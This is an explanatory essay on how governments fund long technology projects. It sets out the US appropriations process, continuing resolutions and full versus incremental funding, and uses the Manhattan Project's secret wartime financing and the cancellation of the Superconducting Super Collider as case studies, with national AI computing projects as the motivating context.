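# Annual budgets, stopgap funding and cancellation: can a government finance a long technology project?

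## How a government pays for a project that lasts many years

Governments have paid for many of the largest technology projects in history, including the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the big particle accelerators. Projects of this size commonly take five to twenty years. But most legislatures vote public money one year at a time, so a ten-year project may need ten successful votes, often under more than one government. Public agencies can seldom raise much of their capital before they start to build, as private companies can. This difference matters more now that governments are planning national artificial intelligence (AI) projects, which must buy a lot of computing equipment early.

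The United States has the best documented budget process, and its terms are useful for describing the others. Its fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026. Congress typically works on 12 regular spending bills each session, each for a group of agencies. About 70% of federal payments in FY2021 were made without a yearly vote, under standing laws such as the one that created Social Security pensions (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). Accelerators, spacecraft and government supercomputers normally depend on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year.

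### One dollar from request to payment

Suppose the Department of Energy wants to build a computing center and needs funding to start in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), the process starts about 18 months earlier, in the spring of 2026, when the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sends agencies its planning guidance. The department submits its request to OMB in September 2026. OMB's examiners may reduce or remove the funding, and they return their decision in a step called passback. The department can appeal to OMB's director and sometimes to the president. It generally cannot ask Congress for the money directly, because since 1921 most agencies have had to send their requests through the president.

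The president's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday of February 2027. It is only a recommendation, and Congress can drop the computing center or add one the president left out.

Congress handles policy and money in separate laws. An authorization creates a program or sets a ceiling on its spending. An appropriation lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose during a stated period. Under the rules of both chambers, an appropriation should follow an authorization, but the chambers can waive this rule, and an agency can still spend money appropriated without an authorization. An agency with a $5 billion authorization and no appropriation has nothing to spend, so an announcement that Congress has "authorized" billions for a technology does not mean that the money is available.

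A subcommittee can leave a project's funding out of its appropriations bill, the full committee or either chamber can remove it, and the president can veto the bill. If the funding survives, the department receives budget authority, which is permission to make commitments, but no cash moves yet. OMB must first apportion the money, which means releasing it in parts, usually by quarter or by project, and can attach conditions in footnotes. Congressional committees can also ask an agency to delay a planned expense after it notifies them. These holds have no basis in statute, but agencies often respect them.

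When the department signs a contract with a builder, it incurs an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The payment itself is an outlay, and it may come years later as the builder finishes the work. Congress mainly controls obligations and, as Saturno notes, generally does not control outlays directly. Officials or legislators can withhold, cancel or move the money until the contract is signed, but after that the government owes it, and stopping the project means getting out of the contract.

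Even when everyone meets the deadlines, at least a year and a half passes between planning and funding. The Congressional Research Service singles out information technology as a field where this delay causes problems, and cites a 2019 Defense Department study which found that long development cycles could leave software out of date before anyone used it. An agency that specified its AI chips in the spring of 2026 could order them in late 2027 at the earliest.

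### How long the money lasts

Appropriations differ in how long an agency has to sign contracts. One-year money is the default, and an agency can't make new commitments with it after September 30. Multi-year money stays open until the end of a specified later year, and no-year money stays open until the agency has spent it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Policies, Laws, and Other General Requirements for Budget Estimates* (2025) tells agencies to consider requesting multi-year money for assets that take a long time to acquire, including major computer systems.

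An agency must sign contracts within these periods but can pay the bills later. If the computing center had one-year money for FY2028, the department could sign contracts until September 30, 2028 and keep paying the bills under them for five more fiscal years. On September 30, 2033, the Treasury would close the account and cancel any money left in it.

A longer period of availability gives a project more time to use its money but doesn't increase the amount. OMB must still apportion the money each year, even if it is no-year money, because an apportionment may not last longer than one fiscal year. With an advance appropriation, Congress votes the money now, but the agency can use it only from a later fiscal year, and the amount counts against that later year's budget. OMB prefers not to rely on advance appropriations because pushing a project's cost into future budgets gives it an advantage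 over competing projects whose full cost counts in the current budget.

### Paying for the whole item or for one year of it

Under full funding, Congress appropriates the entire cost of an item before the agency signs the contract to build it. Under incremental funding, Congress appropriates enough for the first year's work and leaves the rest to later votes.

Official policy favors full funding. According to OMB's *Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025), an agency should have enough money to complete at least a "useful segment" of a project before committing any of that money. A useful segment is a part worth having even if Congress never pays for another. The first hall of a computing center could qualify, since it can run programs without a second hall. A particle accelerator would need its whole price at once under this policy, because half of its ring would be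 useless alone. OMB favors full funding because building in increments without knowing whether the next will be funded sometimes leads to poor planning, higher costs, canceled projects and the loss of everything already spent.

Congress imposed full funding on the Pentagon's weapon purchases in the 1950s, mainly to see each weapon's total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*, from 2007, describes the old worry that the military would start buying something before anyone had stated, or perhaps understood, the full price. Without the rule, money can become very hard to trace. In FY1995, Congress approved $546.4 million, ostensibly for two military transport ships, through a fund that the policy did not cover, and the Pentagon used the money to help pay for parts of 16 ships.

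Still, the case for incremental funding is stronger than it appears from OMB's list. A very expensive item funded in a single year can crowd out other programs, and legislators may reject it because of that year's cost, whatever its benefits over thirty years. The federal budget makes this worse because, unlike many state budgets, it does not separate long-lived assets from running costs. The Navy's 2007 plan for the aircraft carrier CVN-78, estimated to cost $10.5 billion, spread the funding over several years. About 35% of the money came between FY2001 and FY2007 for parts with long production times, 26% was to come in FY2008 and 39% in FY2009. Incremental funding also lets a later Congress stop paying for something the country no longer needs, which protects taxpayers but exposes the project to cancellation.

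The Pentagon's full funding rule applies to procurement, the buying of finished equipment, but not to research and development accounts. The Navy paid for its first two Littoral Combat Ships from its research account, so the rule as traditionally applied did not cover them. Projects that have to develop new technology will often draw on research accounts in their early years, so they too may fall outside the rule during that time.

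### When Congress misses its deadline

Congress rarely finishes its 12 annual spending bills by October 1, so it usually passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for some weeks or months, normally at last year's rate. Congress enacted 186 CRs from FY1977 to FY2019, and only three of those fiscal years had none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions*. A CR can also last the full year, as in FY2025, when one covered all 12 bills.

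FY2027 also began under a CR, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 and runs until December 11, 2026 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A program that received $365 million in FY2026 can commit at most about $72 million in the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, even if both parties want to double its budget. At the end of November, neither chamber had completed the regular bills, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another CR as the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March.

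A CR also keeps money in last year's categories. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an Air Force rescue helicopter that was moving from development into production. For FY2020 the Air Force asked for about $200 million less for research and about $224 million more for procurement than the year before. A CR at the old rates would have given the program nearly the right total, but with too much for research and too little for procurement. Without a special provision, the Air Force could not have used the extra research money for procurement.

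New projects fare worse because a CR normally forbids new starts, which are projects or activities that had no funding in the previous year. The current CR bars agencies from using its money to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that lacked funding in FY2026. An agency that had planned to begin a computing center on October 1, 2026, would still be waiting in December, even if no one in Congress opposed it.

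Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a CR. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending Under an Interim Continuing Resolution* gives the example of the Columbia-class missile submarine program, which had previously received only research money and needed to start buying parts in FY2017. An anomaly allowed the program to spend at a yearly rate of $773 million. Another let the Air Force buy KC-46A tankers at a rate of 15 a year instead of the 12 the CR would have allowed. Agencies get far fewer anomalies than they request. Mark Cancian, a defense budget analyst, explained that a CR with too many of them begins to resemble a real appropriations bill and "takes the pressure off" Congress to pass one. The White House has asked for an anomaly in the next CR for Golden Dome, its missile defense program.

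If a continuing resolution (CR) expires and nothing replaces it, a shutdown begins and agencies halt the activities that have no funding. If the current CR lapsed on December 11, an agency that relies on it could not sign a new research contract on December 12 and would have to send home employees whose work does not protect life or property.

Government shutdowns result from the Antideficiency Act, which Congress first passed in 1870 to solve a different problem. Some agencies were spending their year's money early, or signing contracts before Congress had approved the money, which left Congress little choice but to pay. Under the act, officials may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, commit the government to pay before an appropriation exists, or accept unpaid work except in emergencies. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti was the first to conclude that the act requires offices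 to close when funding lapses, in two letters to the president in 1980 and 1981. OMB's guidance still follows those letters.

The act limits long projects even in years without budget disruptions. An agency needs enough budget authority to cover every unconditional promise in a contract, so it cannot use one year's money to sign an unconditional ten-year order for chips or electricity. A private company can sign such an order and rely on future income to pay for it.

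### Taking money back, and voting it by another route

An appropriation is a law, and a later law can undo it. A rescission cancels money that Congress has appropriated and an agency has not yet obligated. If the computing center had $500 million and the department had signed contracts for $200 million, Congress could rescind the other $300 million. Congress does this regularly on its own initiative. The president can also propose a rescission and withhold the money for up to 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers it. He must then release the money unless Congress has agreed to the rescission.

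Impoundment is the executive's delay or refusal to spend money the legislature has appropriated. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president may delay spending to prepare for contingencies, to capture savings or where a law specifically allows it, but not because he dislikes the program. In the summer of 2019 OMB used apportionment footnotes to block military aid for Ukraine that Congress had already funded, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, ruled that this broke the act. Apportionments are routine budget documents, which suggests how easily the executive can stop money between the vote and the contract. One-year money is the most exposed because it expires if the delay lasts past September 30.

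Congress can also provide money outside the 12 yearly spending bills, through a procedure for budget laws called reconciliation. Most bills need the support of three-fifths of senators to reach a vote, but reconciliation limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass the bill. With 51 votes, a majority party could give a technology program $10 billion to use over five years. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that calls for such a bill. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, senators can also strike out provisions that are not about the budget, so it is easier for a majority to fund a project through reconciliation than to set the rules for running it.

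### Why legislatures keep the yearly vote

The US Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, but it does not require a new one every year. Congress has nonetheless made appropriations for single fiscal years since it first met in 1789, mainly to control the executive. An agency that needs a new appropriation each year has a reason to listen to Congress, even where Congress has no other hold over it. For example, after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, agencies may regard a committee's demand to approve a shift of funds as having no legal force. The Congressional Research Service observes that they may comply anyway, because Congress could cut their next appropriation. Guaranteeing money for ten years would make a project more secure but weaken Congress's control for the whole period.

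### Four ways the money can fail

People who complain about unstable public funding often mean different problems. One is that the appropriation is for the right amount and purpose but arrives months after the project needed it, so suppliers and new staff have to wait. A shutdown is the most extreme form of this delay.

Money is frozen when the agency has it but cannot use it as the project now requires. The rescue helicopter had this problem under a continuing resolution, when its funds were in last year's accounts. An apportionment footnote can have the same effect even when Congress has passed every bill on time. A project with frozen money may be able to pay its existing staff but not begin the next stage of construction.

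Congress may withdraw a project's money by rescinding a balance the project already has, or by declining to vote the next increment that it had good reason to expect. Full funding protects well against a refused increment but less well against a rescission. A project that receives its whole budget at the start will hold large sums for years before they are under contract, and a later Congress can cancel those sums. The money becomes safer as the agency signs contracts, so the pace of contracting matters as much as the size of the first appropriation.

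The fourth risk is that the project keeps its money but its purpose changes. Congress usually appropriates a lump sum to an account that covers several activities. An agency may shift funds among those activities, which is called reprogramming, unless a statute forbids it. Moving money to a different account requires specific permission in law. Congress often limits reprogramming. In 2023, for example, the Department of Homeland Security had to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before using it to add more than $5 million or 10%, whichever was less, to an existing program. But a new administration with different priorities can still change a good deal within such limits, and it can ask Congress to let it do more. Narrow wording in the appropriation is the obvious protection, but it can hinder a project whose technology is still changing, because the managers may need the same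 freedom to move money that a hostile administration would use.

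## The Manhattan Project: secret wartime money

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual example of a government paying for a huge technology project at speed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, observed that someone calls for a new one almost every week, for cancer, solar power or another cause. Supporters of a state AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project too. But the Manhattan Project's managers never had to defend it in an open yearly vote. The Army paid for nearly all of it from general wartime accounts, and very few of the legislators who approved the money knew it was for a bomb.

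### From $6,000 to $2 billion

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, records that the first money was a $6,000 transfer from the Army and Navy. It was for materials that a government committee had recommended in November 1939, when the work was still laboratory physics. From 1940 the money came through the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), and from 1941 through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which President Franklin Roosevelt placed inside his executive office. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* quotes Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the OSRD, as recalling that nothing got done in Washington "unless you organized under the wing of the president". This stage was cheap. In February 1942 Bush's colleague James Conant thought that research on all five candidate methods of making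 bomb fuel might cost $10 million to $17 million.

Factories cost far more. In the December report *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) put the whole program at about $400 million, but warned that there were too many unknowns for a reliable estimate. The Army's Chief of Engineers had already supplied $85 million from his construction funds. Bush wanted Roosevelt to get the other $315 million from Congress early in 1943.

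Normally a committee would have examined that request. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) reports that Bush told Roosevelt that defending it before appropriators would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" and suggested asking for money the president could spend at his discretion. Bush also feared that any committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, 1942.

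Bush's report also asked for two powers that the Antideficiency Act normally denies officials. The Chief of Engineers would be allowed to sign contracts for more money than he had, and to pay the bills from any funds under his control until new money arrived. The government would also promise to cover its contractors against any loss from the work, without limit. Companies could therefore start building before the government had found the money to pay them.

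Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department needed more, its officials met the House subcommittee on military appropriations in secret. They mentioned the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason the Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production" requests were so large.

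The surviving totals don't match budget years exactly, but they show how fast spending grew. The table's amounts for the rest of 1945 and for 1946 are approximate because they are differences between cumulative totals.

| Period | Amount | Source of the money or figure |
|---|---|---|
| From late 1939 | $6,000 | Army and Navy transfer (Smyth) |
| 1940–41 | $0.5 million | NDRC (Department of Energy) |
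| 1941–43 | $14.6 million | OSRD (Department of Energy) |
| By December 1942 | $85 million made available | Corps of Engineers construction funds (Bush) |
| All spending to mid-February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Mainly the two Army accounts (Patterson) |
| Rest of 1945 | about $0.7 billion | Total of $1.89 billion by December, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* |
| 1946 | about $0.3 billion | Final total of $2.2 billion, from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* |

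The Congressional Research Service calculated that the project took about 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending in its peak year. Apollo later reached the same share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service gives the peak year as 1946, while Brookings gives 1944. The earlier date fits the other evidence better, since spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

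The final cost was about five times Bush's estimate and about 15 times an earlier estimate of $148 million. The estimates had already risen between June and December 1942, and Bush gave two reasons. Scientists had raised their estimate of the material needed for a bomb from 5–10 kilograms to as much as 25, so the plants had to be bigger. Bush had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two by the end of the year, but did not think it safe to go below three.

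Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that about 80% of the project's money paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, while 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. Construction and other one-time purchases probably made up nearly three-quarters of the total. So the government had to commit most of the money before it had proof that a bomb would work.

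Success was still in doubt in the summer of 1944. The electromagnetic uranium plant kept breaking down, the even more expensive gaseous diffusion plant lacked a usable filter, and the plutonium reactors in Washington State were short of fuel. If Congress had held an open appropriations hearing that summer, officials would have had to explain why they were spending $100 million a month on three troubled plants, at several times the original estimate. Congress might well have paid anyway because of the war, but it could also have told them to pick one method and close the other plants.

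### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the Army could no longer fund the project with money meant for other things, and officials worried that Germany was ahead. New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson reconstructed what happened next and described it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn and a few other House leaders. Senators had a separate meeting, which Marshall could not attend. One senator got a phone call an hour beforehand telling him to keep where he was going secret, even from his staff.

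The officials asked the leaders to provide $800 million, hide it in the military spending bill and discourage questions about it. The leaders agreed, and the money went through under "expediting production", which any reader would have taken to mean making weapons faster. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the bill's contents, though one senator objected to an unrelated provision. In the committee hearings, members argued about the training of air cadets and passed over the item that contained the bomb's funding.

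Seven or eight members of Congress knew about the secret project. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended the Senate meeting, wrote in his memoir that he was astonished to hear of a single bomb tens of thousands of times as powerful as TNT. The leaders knew what they were buying, though they had no independent way to judge whether it would work or what it should cost. The Congressional Research Service, citing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and other experts, describes the funding as a "blank check" from leaders who remained "completely in the dark". That description seems too strong for the leaders who were briefed.

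Rayburn later told a historian that he once saw one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

### How officials handled members who asked

Many more members of Congress knew that a very large project was under way. About 120,000 people worked at its sites, and some of them or their neighbors wrote to their representatives. Patterson reported rumors of waste and expensive housing, and a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

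Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When the committee decided to visit the plutonium site in Washington State, the War Department refused, and Stimson asked Truman to trust him. Truman did learn something of the project's purpose, and according to a biography that Wellerstein cites, he passed it on to a constituent, so Bush had reason to fear leaks.

Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, was harder to put off because he sat on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money. He regularly inspected military sites, apparently at his own expense, and became suspicious when officials would not let him into Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Patterson talked him out of a visit early in 1944. A year later Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into Expediting Production. He told the members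 that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several questions. They raised no objection, but Engel was very angry that the War Department refused to give him any details.

On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two more senior Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the project, but that Bush and some of the country's best industrial companies supported it. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the public's money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. As a compromise, Taber and Wigglesworth suggested giving him a rough breakdown of the spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant, which would show what the Army had built but not why. Patterson recommended accepting the compromise before the House debated the funding the following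 Wednesday.

Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge. Groves wrote that they were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's account.

### Why it worked

The war was the main reason the Manhattan Project could be funded in secret. Members of Congress could assume that voters supported military spending, and the government censored the press. Congress was also giving the executive unusual freedom in other areas. In July 1942, for instance, it voted Roosevelt an emergency fund for national security that he could spend without regard to the usual laws on federal spending and hiring.

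The military accounts were also enormous. In 1996 dollars, the United States had spent about $20 billion on the bomb by August 1945, according to Brookings, compared with $64 billion on tanks and roughly $3.3 trillion on the whole war. In a budget of that size, even $800 million could pass as an ordinary munitions expense. It also helped that a few leaders controlled the bill and could keep members from raising questions on the floor.

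Finally, the project took only about two and a half years from the start of full-scale work in early 1943 to the bombing of Hiroshima. Roosevelt won reelection in that time, so the project faced no change of administration until he died in April 1945. Truman, whose committee had been unable to visit the plutonium site, succeeded him, but by then most of the plants were built and the first test was three months away.

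### Could a government do it again?

Some of the 1944 method has become routine. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner, who regards the "expediting production" item as the first American black budget. A black budget is spending whose purpose the government hides from the public and most legislators. During the Cold War, the government funded many other activities this way and hid much of the spending in the Air Force's budget.

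Congress has since set up permanent oversight of secret spending. The intelligence committees review the spy agencies' budgets, and the Pentagon must report its most sensitive programs, called special access programs, to the committees that handle defense policy and money. For a few of these programs, the defense secretary can limit the details to eight members of Congress, the chair and senior minority member of each of four committees, which is about as many members as knew of the bomb in 1944.

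A president could still legally keep a project's purpose within a very small group, but hiding its cost would be much harder. A project that took 0.4% of today's US economy would need roughly $120 billion a year. The government now publishes a yearly total for intelligence spending, which was a little over $100 billion in FY2024, so hiding the project there would more than double the published figure. The regular defense budget is larger, but $120 billion would still be more than a tenth of it, with no world war to explain the increase. A secret program costing a few billion dollars a year is much more plausible.

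The physical work would also attract attention. A computing center needs far fewer workers than Oak Ridge did, but it needs a lot of electricity and very large orders of chips, often from companies that report their sales to investors every quarter. Even the nuclear weapons program no longer hides most of its costs. When Wellerstein looked at a dispute in 2011 over whether the program would cost $200 billion or $700 billion over ten years, he found that classification had little to do with it.

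Many people on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that Congress could not keep such a secret, because a member who knew would want the publicity. She is less sure, since in her experience the senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet, and most other members would never hear of the project.

Even perfect secrecy would not give a project dependable money for ten years. Congress votes most classified funds annually, and a continuing resolution can hold them at the previous year's rate. A secret project also has few defenders if one of the informed leaders retires or changes his mind, because its managers can't appeal to the public or to the rest of Congress. Engel threatened an investigation about a year after the 1944 briefings, even though the country was at war. A ten-year project would have to satisfy members like him through five Congresses.

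## The Superconducting Super Collider: ended by a yearly vote

Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) had to win an open vote in Congress every year. The Department of Energy planned to build this particle accelerator in a ring tunnel 54 miles around near Waxahachie, Texas. It would have driven beams of protons into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists could study what matter is made of. Its energy would have been about 20 times that of the largest American accelerator of the time. In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction (Riordan 2016). Congress ended the project in October 1993, after it had cost about $2 billion.

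### The budget year by year

In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the SSC would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996, according to General Accounting Office (GAO) testimony, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993). For FY1989 Congress refused to pay for any construction, and the department moved the completion date back two years to 1998 (*SSC Faces Uphill Battle for Funds*, The Scientist). The department's *FY 1990 Congressional Budget Request* then raised the total to $5.9 billion, still based on the 1986 design. The department attributed the increase to new inflation figures and "slippage in funding profile", meaning that money was arriving later than planned.

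The next increase came instead from design changes. The Department of Energy's *FY 1991 Congressional Budget Request* kept the old total but warned that engineers were revising the design. They had found risks that could keep the machine from reaching its planned collision rate, and Riordan puts the cost of reducing those risks at roughly $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, proposed lowering the energy by an eighth to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but an advisory panel insisted on full energy. The Department of Energy's *FY 1992 Congressional Budget Request* raised the total to $8.25 billion.

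| Fiscal year | Request ($ million) | Appropriation ($ million) | Official total cost at the time | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | — | 33.0 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| 1989 | — | 98.1 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| 1990 | 250.0 | 216.9 | $5.9 billion | 1998 |
| 1991 | 317.9 | 242.9 | $5.9 billion, under revision | 1998 |
| 1992 | 533.7 | 482.6 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| 1993 | 650.0 | 517.0 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
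| 1994 | 640.0 | Shutdown costs only | About $10.25 billion, provisional | About 2002 |

The last row's request and provisional total come from the Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request*. The department's later budgets do not list its requests for FY1988 and FY1989. The appropriation figures reflect small cuts made after the main vote. For FY1990, for example, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $225 million (Los Angeles Times, *Joint Panel Approves $225 Million for Superconducting Super Collider*), and general spending reductions then cut about $8 million.

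From FY1990 to FY1993, Congress provided about a sixth less than the presidents requested. The requests could also be lower than planned. In January 1989 the department expected to need $393 million of federal money in FY1991, but a year later it requested $318 million, and it received $243 million.

The plan also required Congress to vote for a larger amount almost every year. In its budget request of early 1992, the Department of Energy expected total funding, including money from Texas and abroad, to rise from $623 million in FY1992 to $1.3 billion in FY1996. According to a footnote in the request, the amounts for later years were higher than the White House budget office had allowed. The official $8.25 billion total therefore depended on money the president had not yet agreed to ask for.

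### The Senate rescue of 1992

In 1991 the project looked safe. It employed 1,100 people and had awarded contracts in 43 states, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that its momentum might be "all-but-unstoppable". GAO's *Federal Research* testimony of April 1992 similarly predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep paying as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign money never came.

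Two months later, on June 17, 1992, the House voted 232 to 181 to end the project. The historian Daniel Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that the project's supporters then turned to the Senate. Their leader there was J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who ran the subcommittee that wrote the energy spending bill. He had opposed the SSC but changed his mind after General Dynamics agreed to make the collider's magnets at a large factory in his state.

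In August the Senate rejected an attempt to remove the SSC's funding by 62 votes to 36, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and gave the project $550 million. A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to agree on a single bill. Johnston led the senators, and another supporter, Tom Bevill of Alabama, led the House members. They split the difference between the Senate's $550 million and the $483 million recommended by the House Appropriations Committee, which the full House had already rejected when it voted to end the project. The House nevertheless approved the spending bill on September 17, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992).

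The SSC received $517 million, $133 million less than requested. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) quotes the project director's estimate that the SSC would cost $200 million more and finish about six months late if Congress did not make up the shortfall the next year.

### How a slower schedule raises the total

A cut of $133 million can cost $200 million because a large project has expenses that don't shrink when the work slows down. Suppose a machine needs $1 billion of parts and construction at today's prices. The laboratory building it also spends $50 million a year on managers, engineers, security and rent, however much it builds that year. Prices rise 3% a year.

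With $250 million a year, rising with inflation, the laboratory can do $200 million of construction a year and finish in five years. If the legislature provides only $175 million a year, also rising with inflation, fixed costs still take $50 million, so construction falls to $125 million a year and lasts eight years. The laboratory has to pay its staff for three more years and buy more of its parts after prices have risen. Its suppliers, who hired workers and bought tools for the faster schedule, ask for new terms, which might add $30 million to the cost.

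| Cost ($ million) | Five-year schedule | Eight-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Construction at today's prices | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed laboratory costs | 250 | 400 |
| Inflation | 77 | 156 |
| Renegotiated contracts | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,327 | 1,586 |

The legislature has cut the yearly budget by 30% and raised the total cost by about 20%. Part of that increase is inflation, which is less serious than it looks because the government pays it in later dollars that are worth less. The real loss is the extra $180 million for staff and contracts. But the official SSC estimates included inflation, and Congress argued about those totals.

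Because of fixed costs, a project can also get too little money each year ever to finish. If the legislature in this example gave the laboratory $60 million a year and never raised it, fixed costs alone would exceed the budget by the eighth year. The SSC's managers found that their project had such a limit. Rezendes testified that with federal funding of $650 million a year, the project would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. With $550 million a year it could not be finished, because overhead and inflation would use up most of the money after FY2000. An Energy Department official objected that these calculations assumed the managers would not change how they built the machine, and that with enough warning they could reorganize the work to fit a smaller budget, up to a point.

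In January 1993, in the last days of the Bush administration, the energy secretary tried to avoid the problem by asking Congress to provide all the remaining federal money, $5.5 billion, in FY1994. This would have been full funding, but it would have come four years after construction started. GAO replied that even this would not guarantee that the SSC finished on time or within its budget.

President Bill Clinton said he supported the project, but his first budget began the most expensive delay in its history. To reduce spending over the next few years, the budget requested $640 million for FY1994 but planned only $551 million for FY1995 and $591 million for FY1997, close to the level at which the laboratory had said it could never finish the collider. The plan relied on a jump to $812 million in FY1998. The department estimated that the slower schedule would add three years and about $2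 billion.

The new schedule helped push Rezendes's estimate above $11 billion. He started from the official $8.25 billion and added at least $1.6 billion for the delay. He also added $1.2 billion for detectors, land and other items that the department had left out.

A higher total made the next vote harder to win. Congress had limited the federal share to $5.6 billion, so supporters would have to ask for a higher limit. Earlier administrations had also promised that about a third of the money would come from outside the federal government. The department had been looking for $1.8 billion from Texas and other countries in 1989, and by 1992 it needed $2.6 billion. Texas had tied its payments to the pace of federal funding, so a federal cut could slow the state's money too. Cutting the budget because the project was over its estimate would have raised the estimate again.

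### The votes of 1993

On June 24, 1993, Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, offered an amendment to cut $400 million from the SSC's funding and use the rest to shut the project down. The House passed it 280 to 150, as AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) records. That week, the House also came within one vote of canceling the space station.

Johnston won again in the Senate, which voted 57 to 42 on September 30 to keep the SSC. The conference committee put the full amount back into the energy and water spending bill, so members who wanted to end the SSC would have to send back a bill that also funded many other projects.

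On October 19 John Myers, an Indiana Republican who supported the SSC, tried to prevent a direct vote on it by proposing to return the bill to the conference committee without instructions. The House refused by 264 votes to 159, which according to AIP allowed Slattery to make his own proposal. He moved to return the bill with instructions for the House's negotiators to end the SSC. His motion passed by 282 to 143, and this time the Senate could not save the project.

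Closing the collider was expensive too. GAO's *Federal Research* review of the shutdown gives the department's March 1994 estimate of $568 million, including $173 million to settle subcontracts and $78 million in severance. That was before any settlement with Texas, which wanted compensation for its own investment.

### Why the House turned against it

Johnston blamed the defeat on the 113 members who entered the House after the 1992 election, many of whom had promised to cut spending. They made the defeat larger but did not cause it. They opposed the SSC by almost three to one, but members who had served before the election also voted against it, by 200 to 111, as Kevles points out. The House had also already voted to end the project before the election.

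The federal deficit is a better explanation. A 1990 budget law capped the category of spending that included research, so other fields of science could expect to lose money if the SSC's budget grew. Slattery told the House that members could worry less about such projects if there were no $300 billion deficit, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Still, the same members narrowly spared the space station, so they were willing to make exceptions for some very expensive projects.

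Kevles thinks the SSC did not qualify as an exception because the Cold War had ended. For decades Congress had paid for particle physics partly because nuclear physics had produced the bomb, and something equally important might turn up. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the SSC if the United States were in a scientific race with a power like the Soviet Union. This explanation fits the change in House votes between 1989 and 1992. But the recession, the spending caps and the higher cost estimate came in the same three years, so we can't tell from the vote counts how much each factor mattered.

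A lack of foreign money also hurt the SSC. The department wanted $1.7 billion from other countries but had received only about $15 million by December 1992. Japan was the main hope. In early 1993 officials drafted a letter for Clinton to ask the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that the request could make the SSC seem more important to the United States than Japan's help with aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan, who found the memos in 2014, believes that a Japanese contribution might have saved the project. The contribution would have had to change about 70 votes in October, which seems a lot for a payment that would have covered less than a tenth of the cost.

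Other countries had reasons not to help pay for the SSC. The Reagan administration had promoted it as a way to restore American leadership in physics, so foreign governments would have been paying to become junior partners. Congress wanted their money but did not want to give up jobs or control of the technology in return.

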